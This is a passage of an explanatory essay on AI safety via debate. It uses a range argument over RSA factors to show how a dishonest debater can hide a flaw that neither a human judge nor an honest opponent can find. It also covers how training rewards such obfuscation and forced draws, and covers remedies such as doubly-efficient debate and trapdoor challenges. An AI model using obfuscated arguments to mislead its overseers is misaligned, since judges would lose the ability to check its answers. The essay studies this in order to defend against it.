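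Conversely, anyone who knows p can find the false subrange by comparing p with the cut. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number. *New RSA number factored*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, prints both primes. If debaters had known only that each prime has 431 bits, they could have placed the smaller one between about 3.99 × 10¹²⁹ and 4.70 × 10¹²⁹, and Dishonest could have cut that range at 4.35 × 10¹²⁹. The smaller prime is about 4.40 × 10¹²⁹, so the subclaim about the upper half is false.

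Within a single debate, too, if Honest names the right subrange at every step, the leaf contains p, and a short search of the leaf finds it. An opponent that wins by the descent has therefore factored N, whether by skill or by luck.

### The first half of the descent is enough

We couldn't expect to have the guide even if it stopped working halfway down. In *Efficient Factoring Based on Partial Information*, Rivest and Shamir (1986) imagined a codebreaker who can ask a limited number of yes-or-no questions about N, gets true answers without having to compute them, and must then factor N in polynomial time. They had practical leaks in mind, such as the loss of the equipment that generated the primes. If N has n bits and its two primes have n/2 bits each, n/2 questions are enough, because the codebreaker can ask for every bit of one prime. Rivest and Shamir showed that about n/3 questions are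 enough, or about 683 for a 2,048-bit number.

Rivest and Shamir's codebreaker asks for the leading bits of p. These give an approximation p₀, and dividing N by p₀ gives an approximation r₀ to the larger prime. The unknown corrections x and y then satisfy (p₀ + x)(r₀ + y) = N. With N = 1357, p₀ = 20 and r₀ = 67, the equation becomes 67x + 20y + xy = 17. Its solution is x = 3 and y = −8, which gives the factors 23 and 59. Trying values of x works in this example but is impossible when x has hundreds of bits, so they treated the product xy as a small error and looked for whole numbers x and y that nearly solve the equation without it. A known algorithm does this quickly, but the error is small enough only if the codebreaker has the leading two thirds of p's bits.

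Coppersmith (1996), in *Finding a Small Root of a Bivariate Integer Equation*, reduced this to half of p, or n/4 bits, by keeping the product. His method goes roughly as follows:

1. Multiply the equation by various powers of x and y. This produces many equations with the same solution.
2. Treat every combination xⁱyʲ as a separate unknown. The true solution then corresponds to an unusually short vector in a lattice, which is a regular grid of points in many dimensions.
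3. Apply a standard algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices. It yields a second equation in x and y that is not just a multiple of the first.
4. Combine the two equations to eliminate y, and solve for x.

For a 2,048-bit number, the method needs the leading 512 bits of p. Each correct halving of the range gives about one more leading bit, so a guide that is right for the first 512 levels and useless afterwards would still be enough to factor N. (If Dishonest starts from the narrower window for RSA-2048, 509 levels are enough.) Morain, Renault and Smith mention in *Deterministic Factoring with Oracles* (2018) that such bits sometimes leak when an attacker takes measurements from the hardware that uses the secret primes.

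The result helps Honest a little, because it makes the lower half of the descent easy. Once the dispute reaches the right range of about 2⁵¹² numbers, Honest can calculate the factor and name the correct subranges from there on. A judge could also check much bigger leaves, because Coppersmith's method either finds the factor in a range of that size or shows that the range has none. Dishonest's tree for RSA-2048 would then have about 10¹⁵³ leaves instead of 2¹⁰⁰¹, which is still far too many to check.

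The guide doesn't have to be right every time. If it were right 99% of the time, independently at each of 512 levels, it would be right at all of them for about one number in 170. For the other numbers, it would just fail to find a factor, which would do no harm.

Even a guide that is right 60% of the time might be enough. In the upper half of the descent, the ranges are so large that moving the cut by a few hundred numbers almost never changes the correct answer, so one can ask the guide about a thousand neighbouring cuts and go with the majority. If its mistakes at those cuts are independent, the chance of a wrong majority anywhere in the 512 levels is below one in 100,000. Without independence, asking again may not help. For example, a guide that always names the lower half is right about half the time, but it gives the same answer at every neighbouring cut. If factoring is infeasible,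 Honest cannot have even a modest advantage over guessing of the kind that repeated questions would increase.

Rivest and Shamir conjectured that far fewer than n/3 questions would be enough, and left open whether the number has to grow in proportion to n. Coppersmith describes a different approach by Ueli Maurer that needs only εn questions, for any fixed fraction ε above zero, and has a small chance of failure. If ε is one hundredth, that would be about 20 questions for a 2,048-bit N, but the guarantee applies only to sufficiently large N and its analysis relies on an unproved conjecture. Maurer's codebreaker may ask any yes-or-no question, and the useful ones don't concern the position of p. His result doesn't reduce the 512 levels, because the descent gives information only about ranges.

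Some other facts about N would also reveal the factor, such as how many numbers from 1 to N share no factor with it other than 1. If N is the product of two primes p and r, this count is (p − 1)(r − 1), which is 1,276 for 1357. The sum of the primes is then 1357 + 1 − 1276 = 82, and the only two numbers with sum 82 and product 1357 are 23 and 59. Honest can be certain that N is composite without being able to calculate this count.

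### A search whose solution must exist

Complexity theorists put problems like Honest's in TFNP, the class of search problems in which a solution always exists and is easy to check, though it may be hard to find. Factoring belongs to TFNP if the input is limited to composite numbers. Jeřábek points out in *Integer factoring and modular square roots* (2012) that this relies on the AKS test, because it must be possible to check quickly that the input is composite.

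Researchers sort the problems in TFNP by the argument that guarantees a solution exists. One such argument is that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole (the pigeonhole principle). Another is that when an odd number of people pair off, somebody is left over. Neither argument shows which pigeons share or who is left over. Jeřábek showed how to turn factoring into either a pigeonhole search or a pairing search, so a fast method for all searches of either kind would also factor numbers quickly. His conversion uses random choices, but he proved that they are unnecessary if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true.

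Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2018), in *Towards a unified complexity theory of total functions*, defined a TFNP problem called WRONG PROOF that closely resembles the one Honest faces. The input uses a small circuit, a fixed network of logical operations, to describe a formal proof with 2ⁿ lines, far too many to write down. Given a line number, the circuit returns that line and the numbers of the earlier lines it is supposed to follow from. Checking one line is quick. Two lines at known positions contradict each other. Since the rules of the proof system are consistent, at least one line doesn't follow in the way stated, and the task is to find such a line.

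Part of their construction is nearly the range argument, written out one number at a time. For any property that is easy to check, they build a long proof that no number has it. The proof goes through the numbers in order. For each one it adds a line stating that this number lacks the property, and then a line stating that no number so far has had it. Applied to the factors of 1357, the middle of the proof would look like this:

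| Line | Is it true? | Is the step correct? |
|---|---|---|
| No number from 2 to 22 divides 1357 | yes | yes |
| 23 does not divide 1357 | no | no |
| No number from 2 to 23 divides 1357 | no | yes |
| 24 does not divide 1357 | yes | yes |
| No number from 2 to 24 divides 1357 | no | yes |

Every later line of the form "no number from 2 to …" is also false, including the conclusion about 2 to 36. Finding a false line is easy, because Fermat's test shows that the conclusion is false. But only one step is incorrect, and finding it means finding 23. Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved more generally that one can quickly recover a number with the property from any error in such a proof.

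The contradiction in their examples comes from a second, correct proof that such a number must exist. Honest's compositeness proof has the same role in the debate. A complete instance of WRONG PROOF therefore contains both sides' arguments, and all the errors are on one side.

WRONG PROOF differs from the debate in that a solver may look at any line in any order, while Honest follows one path and can't go back up. Goldberg and Papadimitriou also fix a precise set of logical rules, and their theorems don't cover debates. They report, based on earlier work in logic, that factoring reduces to WRONG PROOF, so a fast way to find the bad line in every such proof would also factor numbers quickly. Their results don't show the reverse. WRONG PROOF also covers several large families of problems, including finding an equilibrium of a game, and a fast factoring method might not help with those.

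People can sometimes tell from a proof's length alone that it is wrong. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that in resolution, a simple and much-studied proof system, every proof of the pigeonhole principle is exponentially long, so any shorter one must contain an invalid step. Li, Li and Ren (2024) showed in *Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds* that the problem of finding such a step belongs to a certain subclass of TFNP and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

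These classifications relate hard problems to one another, but they don't prove that any of them is hard. The usual evidence that a problem is hard is a proof that it is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. But Goldberg and Papadimitriou recall that no problem in TFNP can be NP-complete unless the classes NP and co-NP are the same, and most researchers believe they are different.

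### How hard factoring is at the end of 2026

The example therefore depends on the assumption that factoring is hard for the debaters, and we can only compare that assumption with what people have managed to factor so far.

The best general method on ordinary computers is the number field sieve, which doesn't search through ranges. Morain and colleagues give its running time as exp((c + o(1))(log N)^(1/3)(log log N)^(2/3)), where c is a constant and o(1) is a term that approaches zero as N grows. This increases faster than any polynomial in the number of digits but much more slowly than the number of candidates for p. *New RSA number factored* equates the strength of a 2,048-bit RSA key with that of a 107-bit secret key, which takes around 10³² guesses to find. The window for the smaller prime of RSA-2048 contains about 10³⁰⁴ primes. Honest should therefore look for p with the sieve rather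 than by trying subranges, so the example is as hard as running the sieve.

The largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had 829 bits from 2020 until 3 September 2026, when Lu announced the factors of RSA-260. Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on the 2020 record, told Scientific American (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*) that he would expect RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation as that record. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 with the company's model Claude. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Lu and Weis both used AI coding agents to adapt existing open-source software to run on graphics processors. Weis thinks many organisations with large numbers of these processors could now factor 1,024-bit keys.

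According to the estimate in the post on Cook's blog, factoring a 2,048-bit number would take about ten billion times as much work as factoring RSA-260, if nobody finds a better algorithm.

A large quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm instead of the sieve. The algorithm finds the order of a base a, which is the smallest positive exponent k for which aᵏ leaves remainder 1 on division by N. For N = 1357 and a = 2, the order is 638. Raising 2 to half that exponent, 319, leaves remainder 530. Since 530² leaves remainder 1, and 530 is neither 1 nor 1356, 530 − 1 must share a factor with 1357. Euclid's method finds that 529 and 1357 share the factor 23.

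In 2019, a quantum computer was estimated to need 20 million noisy qubits (its basic units) running for eight hours to factor a 2,048-bit number. By 2025, the estimate was fewer than a million running for less than a week, on the same assumptions about the hardware. No existing machine comes close to meeting either estimate. According to *New RSA number factored*, quantum computers so far "cannot factor 21 without cheating".

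The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 are harder to assess. The companies said in a joint statement that the findings do not affect the new post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, because those rely on different mathematics. The new standards are meant to replace systems based on factoring and on a related problem, the discrete logarithm. The weaknesses therefore plausibly involve one of these two problems, but the companies named neither.

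Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended. The US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. An AI system with an unpublished factoring method would be an unusual opponent in this debate, because it could name the right subrange without anyone outside the laboratory knowing how.

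### If the debaters could factor

The example poses no difficulty for a debater that can factor numbers of any length. Honest calculates p before the debate begins, compares it with Dishonest's endpoints at every level, and wins at the leaf.

Dishonest could then switch to another problem. The example needs a search whose solution is guaranteed to exist, easy to check and hard to find, and factoring is only one of many. Another uses hash functions, which turn inputs of any length into outputs of a fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, has 256-bit outputs. There are twice as many 257-bit inputs as possible outputs, so at least two of those inputs must have the same output, but nobody has published such a pair. Dishonest could claim that no such pair exists and split the list of all pairs of these inputs into ranges. Goldberg and Papadimitriou number the pairs in this way when they build a flawed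 proof for pigeonhole problems.

Honest would get a better start in this version. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, about 2²⁵⁷ of the roughly 2⁵¹³ pairs match. Both halves of the list then contain matching pairs, and Honest can name either half for about 250 levels. After that, only a few matches are left in the range, and Honest again has no efficient way to find one.

A particular substitute may fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview helped find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. But the supply of substitutes doesn't depend on any one scheme. Goldberg and Papadimitriou cite a result by Pavel Hubáček and colleagues that if NP contains problems that are hard on average, then so does TFNP. Their construction turns any problem of this kind into a very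 long proof with a hidden error. If the problem is hard, the errors must be rare, because otherwise Honest could find one by checking lines at random.

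## What does the judge learn from the one step that gets checked?

When Honest can't tell which subrange contains the factor, it has to guess at every split, so the descent almost always ends at a true leaf.

Suppose Dishonest splits a range into ten subranges, repeats this on two further levels, and so commits itself to 1,000 leaves, exactly one of which is false. Honest has no reason to prefer one subrange to another. As soon as it names a wrong one, everything below is true. In 1,000 such debates, the average outcome is:

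| What happens | Debates |
|---|---|
| Honest goes wrong at the first split | 900 |
| Honest goes wrong at the second split | 90 |
| Honest goes wrong at the third split | 9 |
| Honest reaches the false leaf | 1 |

With width q and depth d, a random path reaches the single false leaf with probability 1/qᵈ.

It makes no difference which debater picks the path. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues let the dishonest player choose which objection to pursue, to test their rules under the worst conditions (*Writeup*, an account of their group's work in late 2019). In the factoring example, Dishonest would steer away from the factor if it could, but it doesn't know where the factor is either.

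Repeating the debate helps only if the tree is small. With 1,000 leaves, it takes 693 debates to have a 50% chance of catching the flaw at least once, and 2,995 to have a 95% chance. For RSA-2048, the tree with 2¹⁰⁰¹ leaves gives a chance of about 1 in 2 × 10³⁰¹ per debate. Even a billion billion debates every second since the Big Bang would have a total chance of less than 1 in 10²⁶⁵.

A few more errors would hardly change this. Barnes and colleagues note that each random choice between two halves discards about half of the remaining errors, so an argument that starts with k errors probably has none left in the part still being examined after much more than log₂(k) levels. A million false leaves would run out after about 20 of the 1,001 levels.

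### Checking leaves and finding nothing wrong

Suppose the judge starts with even odds between two possibilities: either all n leaves are true, or exactly one is false. The judge then checks m different leaves, chosen at random, and finds them all true. If there is no false leaf, this was bound to happen. If there is one, the judge had a chance of 1 − m/n of missing it. By Bayes' rule, the judge should therefore multiply the odds of a flaw by 1 − m/n. For 1,000 leaves, this gives:

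| Leaves checked, all true | Odds of a flaw | Probability of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 49.97% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 47.4% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 33.3% |
| 900 | 0.1 | 9.1% |
| 990 | 0.01 | 1.0% |

To be 99% sure that the argument is sound, the judge has to check 990 of the 1,000 leaves. With 2¹⁰⁰¹ leaves, a million successful checks multiply the odds of a flaw by 0.999…, with 295 nines after the decimal point, which leaves the judge's opinion practically unchanged.

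A single true leaf can be much stronger evidence against a flaw if the opponent is skilled. Let s be the probability that this opponent would reach a false leaf if one existed. A true leaf multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − s. If the opponent never misses, s is 1, and one true leaf rules out a flaw. If it recognises the false subclaim nine times out of ten at each of six levels, s is about 0.53, and a true leaf roughly halves the odds. If it guesses among 1,000 leaves, s is 0.001, and a true leaf barely changes the odds. Barnes told Filan that the "magic" of the method lies in using the debaters' knowledge of where the mistake is. The judge sees the same true leaf in all these cases, and can't tell how strong the evidence is without some idea of s.

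Choosing leaves more cleverly wouldn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues consider a checker who sees the whole tree, has an honest debater to help, and can use earlier results to choose each leaf. For arguments in which every part must hold, they prove that m checks give this checker an advantage of at most m/qᵈ in telling a sound argument from some flawed version of it. For a tree of 1,000 leaves, the checker needs at least 900 checks to be right 95% of the time both when the argument is sound and when it is flawed. The proof assumes that the checker can learn about a leaf only by checking it, so it doesn't rule out shortcuts that use the structure of the problem, such as a fast factoring method.

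### Certain about the whole, unsure about each part

Honest's beliefs are consistent, though they can look odd. In the argument about 4,294,967,297, Dishonest splits the range into sixteen subranges. Honest is certain that at least one of the sixteen subclaims is false, but if each is equally likely to be the false one, it gives each a probability of 15/16, or about 94%, of being true. Similarly, somebody who holds all sixteen tickets in a lottery with one prize is sure of winning but expects any particular ticket to lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same estimate for q subclaims, giving each a probability of 1/q of being false.

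Honest's confidence falls with every split, because it has to name a subrange each time without knowing whether the previous choice was right:

| Claim in dispute | Honest's probability that it is false |
|---|---|
| Main claim | 100% |
| After one split | 6.25% |
| After two splits | 0.39% |
| After three splits | 0.024% |
| After four splits | 0.0015% |

Honest enters the debate certain that Dishonest is wrong and finishes it disputing a statement that Honest itself thinks is almost certainly true.

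Separate probabilities don't convey this position to the judge. A debater who gives each of sixteen subclaims a probability of 15/16 might think the errors are independent, in which case the probability that all sixteen are true is about 36%. That probability is about 94% if the debater thinks the subclaims are either all true or all false, and 0 if the debater thinks exactly one is false.

This is why Barnes and Christiano had debaters state each probability on the assumption that the defender's earlier answers are right. With sixteen subclaims, Honest's numbers are then 15/16, 14/15, 13/14 and so on down to 1/2 and 0. Their product is the probability that all sixteen are true. It is 0, which agrees with Honest's certainty that the argument as a whole is false.

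They still don't direct the judge to the factor. The largest disagreement is now about the last subclaim, which Honest gives 0% and Dishonest close to 100%. But Honest's 0% applies only if the other fifteen subclaims are true. Without that assumption, Honest thinks the last subclaim is 94% likely to be true, like all the others. A judge who follows the dispute to that subclaim will probably find nothing wrong with it, and may conclude that Honest made a bad mistake.

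### The same transcript from a sound argument

The judge also has to deal with dishonest debaters who attack sound arguments. Imagine that an honest debater defends a true conclusion with a long argument in which every step is needed. The dishonest debater can't find a false step, because there isn't one, so it says there must be a flaw somewhere but it can't say where. In another debate, the dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with an equally long argument, and the honest debater truthfully gives the same reply.

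Barnes and Christiano stress that the judge sees almost the same thing in both debates. With one false leaf in 1,000 and one check per debate, the judge would see a difference in only one debate in 1,000.

No simple policy for the judge works in both cases. If the judge accepts every argument until somebody shows a false step, Dishonest wins with the range argument. If the judge rejects an argument whenever the opponent says there is a flaw but can't locate it, a liar can defeat any long, correct argument by saying the same.

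The two debates look alike only if the honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there was one. Barnes and Christiano give three reasons this might happen. The claim may be false. It may be true without the honest debater knowing it. Or the honest debater may know it from having seen many similar arguments, but have no way to pass that experience on to the judge. In the factoring example, the honest debater's short proof that the number is composite may avoid this problem.

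The judge's errors make it even harder to tell a sound argument from a flawed one. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano examined, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to favour the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect. If the judge gets one leaf in a hundred wrong and an argument has 1,000 leaves, the judge will declare a leaf false in 1% of debates when the argument is sound and in about 1.1% when it has one flaw. Even a verdict of "false" is then very weak evidence of a flaw. The judge can avoid such errors when checking a leaf only requires dividing N by a number, but not when it requires interpreting a sentence.

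### What the debaters learn in training

The judge's verdicts are also the training signal. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues described, the last round decides the whole debate, and an argument counts as correct if the opponent can't show a flaw in it. If a debate ended early because no objection was still in dispute, they told the judge to assume that the remaining claims had no obvious objections. In the factoring example this assumption is true, since the flaw isn't obvious to anyone, but it leads the judge to the wrong verdict.

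Suppose a debater gains 1 point for a win and loses 1 point for a defeat. In the tree with 1,000 leaves, Dishonest gains an average of 0.998 points per debate for defending a false answer, and Honest loses the same amount. Dishonest loses about ten of every 10,000 training debates. With numbers as large as RSA-2048, it would in practice never lose. Training makes rewarded moves more frequent, so the debaters learn to use range arguments. They also learn not to say "there is a factor, but I don't know where", because a debater who says this nearly always loses. The developers hoped to use the trained system's opening answers without running a debate, but this reward doesn't train the system to make those answers true.

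If both sides present arguments, the result may be a draw. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains that a debater normally loses if it can't identify a flaw in the other side's argument, so a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument to force a draw. A draw is better for Honest than a loss, but a system that gets the same reward for true and false answers has no reason to prefer the true ones. Barnes told Filan that she worried as much about forced draws as about dishonest wins, because a method whose debates always end in draws is unusable.

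One of the group's rules was meant to favour the debater who knows where the mistake is. Whoever chooses the next part of the argument to examine takes a small points penalty. An honest debater who can find the flaw takes a few penalties and recovers the points by winning, while a dishonest one who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points and gains none. In the factoring example, Honest keeps losing points. If finding the flaw is worth 1 point and Honest has to take the penalty at all three levels of the tree with 1,000 leaves, the attempt is worthwhile only if each penalty is less than 1/3,000 of a point. If neither debater is willing to take the penalty, the debate ends before the flaw is found.

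Scoring a debate only as a win or a loss also discourages debaters from stating their uncertainty honestly. In Barnes and Christiano's example, a claim is 98% likely to be true. If Honest says 98% and Dishonest says 99.99%, the judge will prefer Dishonest's answer 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore changed the scoring to reward accurate probabilities, and later protocols develop this idea further.

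### Arguments that random checks can settle

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if following random paths through it would reveal a flaw. The argument must be either small enough for the judge to find a single error or robust enough that its conclusion can be false only if many of its steps are false.

For a small argument, the descent is hardly needed. If there is enough computing power to check nearly every step, the debaters can write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human checker can go through them. But the original hope was to trust arguments far too long to write out. Barnes and Christiano compared the loss to a drop from PSPACE to a class called MA, if the debaters are limited to polynomial time. MA contains the problems with polynomial-length proofs that a verifier, who may make random choices, can check in polynomial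 time.

Li and colleagues illustrate robustness with a claim that most published papers in a field support some conclusion. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice, the debater making the argument, says that 66 of them support the conclusion. If there is no majority, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it. Someone who checks 16 of the 66 at random will miss all the bad papers less than 1% of the time. But if Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, a single bad paper would remove the majority, and a random check of 16 of the 50 would miss it 68% of the time.

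The difference grows with depth. Suppose an argument has three levels, and each claim above the leaves rests on a two-thirds majority of 99 subclaims. Random sampling among the subclaims that Alice says are true, repeated at each level, catches a false main claim with probability at least 1/64, even though the tree has 970,299 leaves. If every subclaim had to be true, as in the range argument, the probability could be as low as 1 in 970,299.

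Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified with arguments this small or this robust. They write that people supervising AI systems that make such decisions would need either a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or some reason to trust what the systems have learned from training data without checking it through debate.

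## Would a judge be fooled by this particular argument?

A judge would probably not be fooled, and Barnes and Christiano did not expect this argument to be a problem for debate. Honest can explain to the judge that Dishonest only has to check some arithmetic to find a mistake in Honest's proof that N is composite, while Honest has to factor N to find the false claim in the range argument. So if Dishonest finds no mistake in the proof, there is probably none, but the judge learns almost nothing about whether a false subrange exists when Honest can't name one.

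When the opponent finds no flaw, how much the judge learns depends on s, the probability that the opponent would find a flaw if there were one. For the compositeness proof, s is close to 1, so when Dishonest finds no mistake, the odds of a flaw drop almost to zero. An opponent that guesses where the flaw is in the range argument about RSA-2048 has an s of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰¹, so its failure leaves the odds almost unchanged.

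Honest can show that anyone able to name the false subrange at every level could factor N. The judge still has to believe that factoring is hard, which nobody has proved, but Honest can point out that nobody ever claimed the prize for RSA-2048.

Barnes and Christiano also thought it should be possible to recognise arguments of this kind and forbid them. A ban would not hurt honest debaters here, because if N really is prime, they can prove it with a primality test and don't need to go through ranges of possible factors.

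### How the two arguments compare in size

If N has 2,048 binary digits, Fermat's test with base 2 takes about 2,000 squarings. Honest can write each one on its own line, with the multiple of N to subtract and the remainder. Each line has about 1,200 decimal digits, and the whole calculation has about 2.5 million, enough to fill a book of over a thousand pages.

| | Honest's Fermat calculation | Dishonest's range argument |
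|---|---|---|
| Steps when written in full | about 2,000 squarings | about 2¹⁰⁰¹ leaves |
| Time for a computer to check every step | well under a second | far longer than the age of the universe |
| How an opponent finds a mistake | by repeating the calculation | by factoring N |

In the last comment under Barnes and Christiano's post, someone asks why the judge can't simply verify every one of Honest's steps, and nobody answered there. In this example the judge can, since a computer can check them all in a fraction of a second. Barnes and Christiano say their debate rules can tell the two arguments apart only if somebody checks enough of the honest one to be sure no step is wrong. That much checking may be too much work for arguments in general.

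The judge also has to accept the theorem behind the test. Honest needs only the part that a prime always leaves remainder 1, and the proof takes a paragraph. Some composite numbers also leave remainder 1, but N doesn't, so they don't affect Honest's argument.

A judge without a computer couldn't check the whole calculation. Checking one line by hand takes about 760,000 single-digit multiplications, and at one per second, checking every line would take about 50 years. The judge would need a rule that directs attention to a single small step, and would have to trust that Dishonest had looked for a mistake in the rest.

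### When Dishonest gives the same reply

Dishonest can copy Honest's answer and say that some step of the compositeness proof must be wrong, but that it can't say which. In her interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes thought this reply would fail here. The proof is short, finding a mistake in it would fairly obviously be much easier than finding the factors, and an opponent who had found a mistake would show it.

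The reply is stronger when the judge has no good reason to expect the opponent to succeed. Barnes and Christiano mention that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years. One example is a proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Alfred Kempe published the proof in 1879, and it stood for 11 years until Percy Heawood showed the mistake, according to the University of St Andrews' *Alfred Kempe*. During those years, it was true that nobody had found a mistake, but misleading as evidence that the proof was correct. Kempe's readers were not training to win debates against him, so a debater rewarded for finding mistakes might have done better. But the case shows that a judge can overestimate s even when the whole proof is available.

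The reply that some step must be wrong, without saying which, works best against arguments that are too long to check in full and whose steps need human judgement. Length alone isn't enough. A computer can check every line of a long proof written in a language such as Lean, so the reply has no force against such a proof.

One reader of the 2020 post suggested that Honest should answer a suspicious argument by starting a debate about whether it is obfuscated. The main worry in the discussion was that an expert might find an argument suspicious without being able to explain why to the judge. For example, an experienced physicist may feel that an approach to a problem will get messy, but only because of problems they have solved before. In the factoring example, Honest can explain the reason for suspicion in a few sentences.

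### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* describes a debate rule that can use this difference in size. The claimant writes out every step of its argument, the opponent points to one line, and the judge checks that line against the earlier lines it depends on. The claimant wins if the line is correct, and the opponent wins if it isn't.

Suppose N is 1361, which is prime, and Dishonest says it is composite. Dishonest writes out a Fermat calculation with ten squarings and three multiplications, but falsifies one line by writing that 208² leaves remainder 1074, when the remainder is 1073. All the later lines follow correctly from the false one, and the final remainder is 479 instead of 1, which seems to prove that 1361 is composite. Honest repeats the calculation and points to the first line where the results differ. The judge works out that 208² is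 43,264, which is 31 × 1361 + 1073, so Honest wins.

The dishonest debater can't hide a mistake this way, because the honest debater can check a written argument with about as much work as it took to write. If the computation takes T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to at most T log T, and the judge makes a fixed number of human judgements however large T is. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. After training, the developers still run the debate, but without human judges, and they trust the first debater's answer unless the second points out a flaw. If the second points out none, that is now good evidence that the answer is sound, because it could have checked every line.

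Dishonest can write out the range argument only when N is small. For 1357, the argument has 35 lines, and Honest finds the false one, which says that 23 doesn't divide 1357, by doing the divisions. For 4,294,967,297, it has 65,535 lines, and Honest finds the false one about 641. If Dishonest could write a million billion lines, it could write out the argument for numbers of up to about 100 binary digits, which a computer can factor almost at once. For RSA-2048, Dishonest would have to write about 2 × 10³⁰¹ leaves, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Under this rule, Dishonest either can't present the argument or presents one in which Honest can find the false line.

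Dishonest can't make this argument because it is too long to write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, where s is now the number of elementary operations. For RSA-2048, that limit would be only about 1,050 bits if somebody could write out the range argument. The limit doesn't include the length of the debate, which grows in proportion to the computation.

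Repeatedly splitting an argument in half is not a problem in itself. The paper on doubly-efficient debate also has a version for computations that use little memory, in which the claimant gives only the computation's state at its midpoint. The opponent runs the computation and checks whether that state is correct. If it is wrong, the mistake is in the first half; otherwise it is in the second. For a chain of 2,000 squarings, the opponent can narrow the mistake to a single step in 11 such choices, without guessing.

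Many steps in real arguments depend on human opinions, and people disagree. In a version for this case, the claimant states the probability that a person would accept each step. For instance, it might say that three quarters of raters would find a flaw in a certain study. If the opponent objects, the judge asks a sample of raters and compares their answers with the claimant's estimate.

This version works well only if small errors in those probabilities have little effect on the final answer. An average of many yes-or-no answers meets this condition, but a test of whether the number of yes answers is odd doesn't, because changing one answer reverses the result. The number of ratings doesn't grow with the length of the argument. But with the paper's constants, the judge would need tens of millions of ratings if an error in the probabilities could change the chance of a "yes" verdict by no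 more than the size of that error.

### True arguments that are too long to write

The rule also excludes true conclusions whose full arguments are too long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this "a significant sacrifice" in their paper on prover-estimator debate. In their code-review example, the system that wrote the program would have to document how and why every piece of it works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In a recursive debate, it would have to defend only the parts the reviewer questions.

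A reader of the 2020 post had proposed a similar rule, in which both debaters first write a detailed argument and then quote passages from each other's. The reply was that this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but that it limits debate to MA, where the full argument has polynomial length, when the original hope was to cover all of PSPACE.

A true argument could still be too long for people to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the objection that it shouldn't be, since human judgement is itself a kind of computation. Under a widely held assumption about computation, people could follow any calculation an AI system makes if it were broken into steps they can judge, and the number of steps would grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. But if that polynomial is n¹⁰⁰, a problem of size 10 could need 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

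Barnes gave Filan a more practical example, in which a model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To justify the rule fully, the model would have to show how well the rule did on each part of the training data, and an efficient model won't have kept those records. Its answer may be right and its confidence well founded, but it can't write the argument down. Li and colleagues likewise describe doubly-efficient debate as a solution for a more limited class of problems.

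### Asking a fresh copy about a number Honest made

Giving the honest side more computing power can help against weaker forms of obfuscation, but it helps little in the factoring example. A reply in the discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* says these weaker forms are common. A debater asked for the best example of something gives the best one it has found so far, knowing that more work might turn up a better one. An opponent with more computing power can often win such a debate, and the developers can check whether the answer changes when the other side gets the extra power. With factoring, a search produces nothing until it finds the factor. If Honest searches through subranges, doubling its computing power gains it only one of the 1,001 levels.

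*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes a different remedy, which targets Dishonest's claim to know what each subrange contains. Applied to factoring, it works like this:

1. Honest picks two large primes at random and multiplies them.
2. Honest gives the product to a fresh copy of Dishonest that has not seen the debate about N, and asks whether a certain subrange contains a factor.
3. If the copy gets the answer wrong, Honest may continue the debate with this new question, where it knows the factor and can win.
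4. If the copy answers correctly, Honest has to go back to the original argument and dispute a step there.

For 1357, Honest might choose the primes 29 and 53, whose product is 1537. If the copy says that 1537 has no factor from 27 to 31, Honest names 29, and the judge does the division and sees that the copy claimed something it didn't know. The essay calls such a question a trapdoor instance, because whoever made it has a secret way to find the answer. Even at full size, a computer can make one quickly, because large primes are common enough and each candidate takes little time to test.

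Honest must choose its primes the same way as whoever made N, or the copy may recognise the challenge. For example, the product of two random 1,024-bit primes has only 2,047 bits about 39% of the time. If N has 2,048 bits, Honest should throw those shorter products away.

A commenter objected that the copy could truthfully say "I don't know", and Dishonest could then keep claiming to know about N. The respondent conceded this and said the judge would need some reason to think the two numbers are equally hard for Dishonest before treating ignorance about one as evidence of ignorance about the other. The respondent added that nobody knew how to state such a link usefully, and that a different protocol with better properties was on its way.

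Even with factoring, the link isn't certain. If N and Honest's products come from the same random process, a general method that works on N should usually work on the products too. But Dishonest might know something about N alone, perhaps because somebody leaked one of its prime factors. It could then answer every question about N truthfully without knowing anything about any other number.

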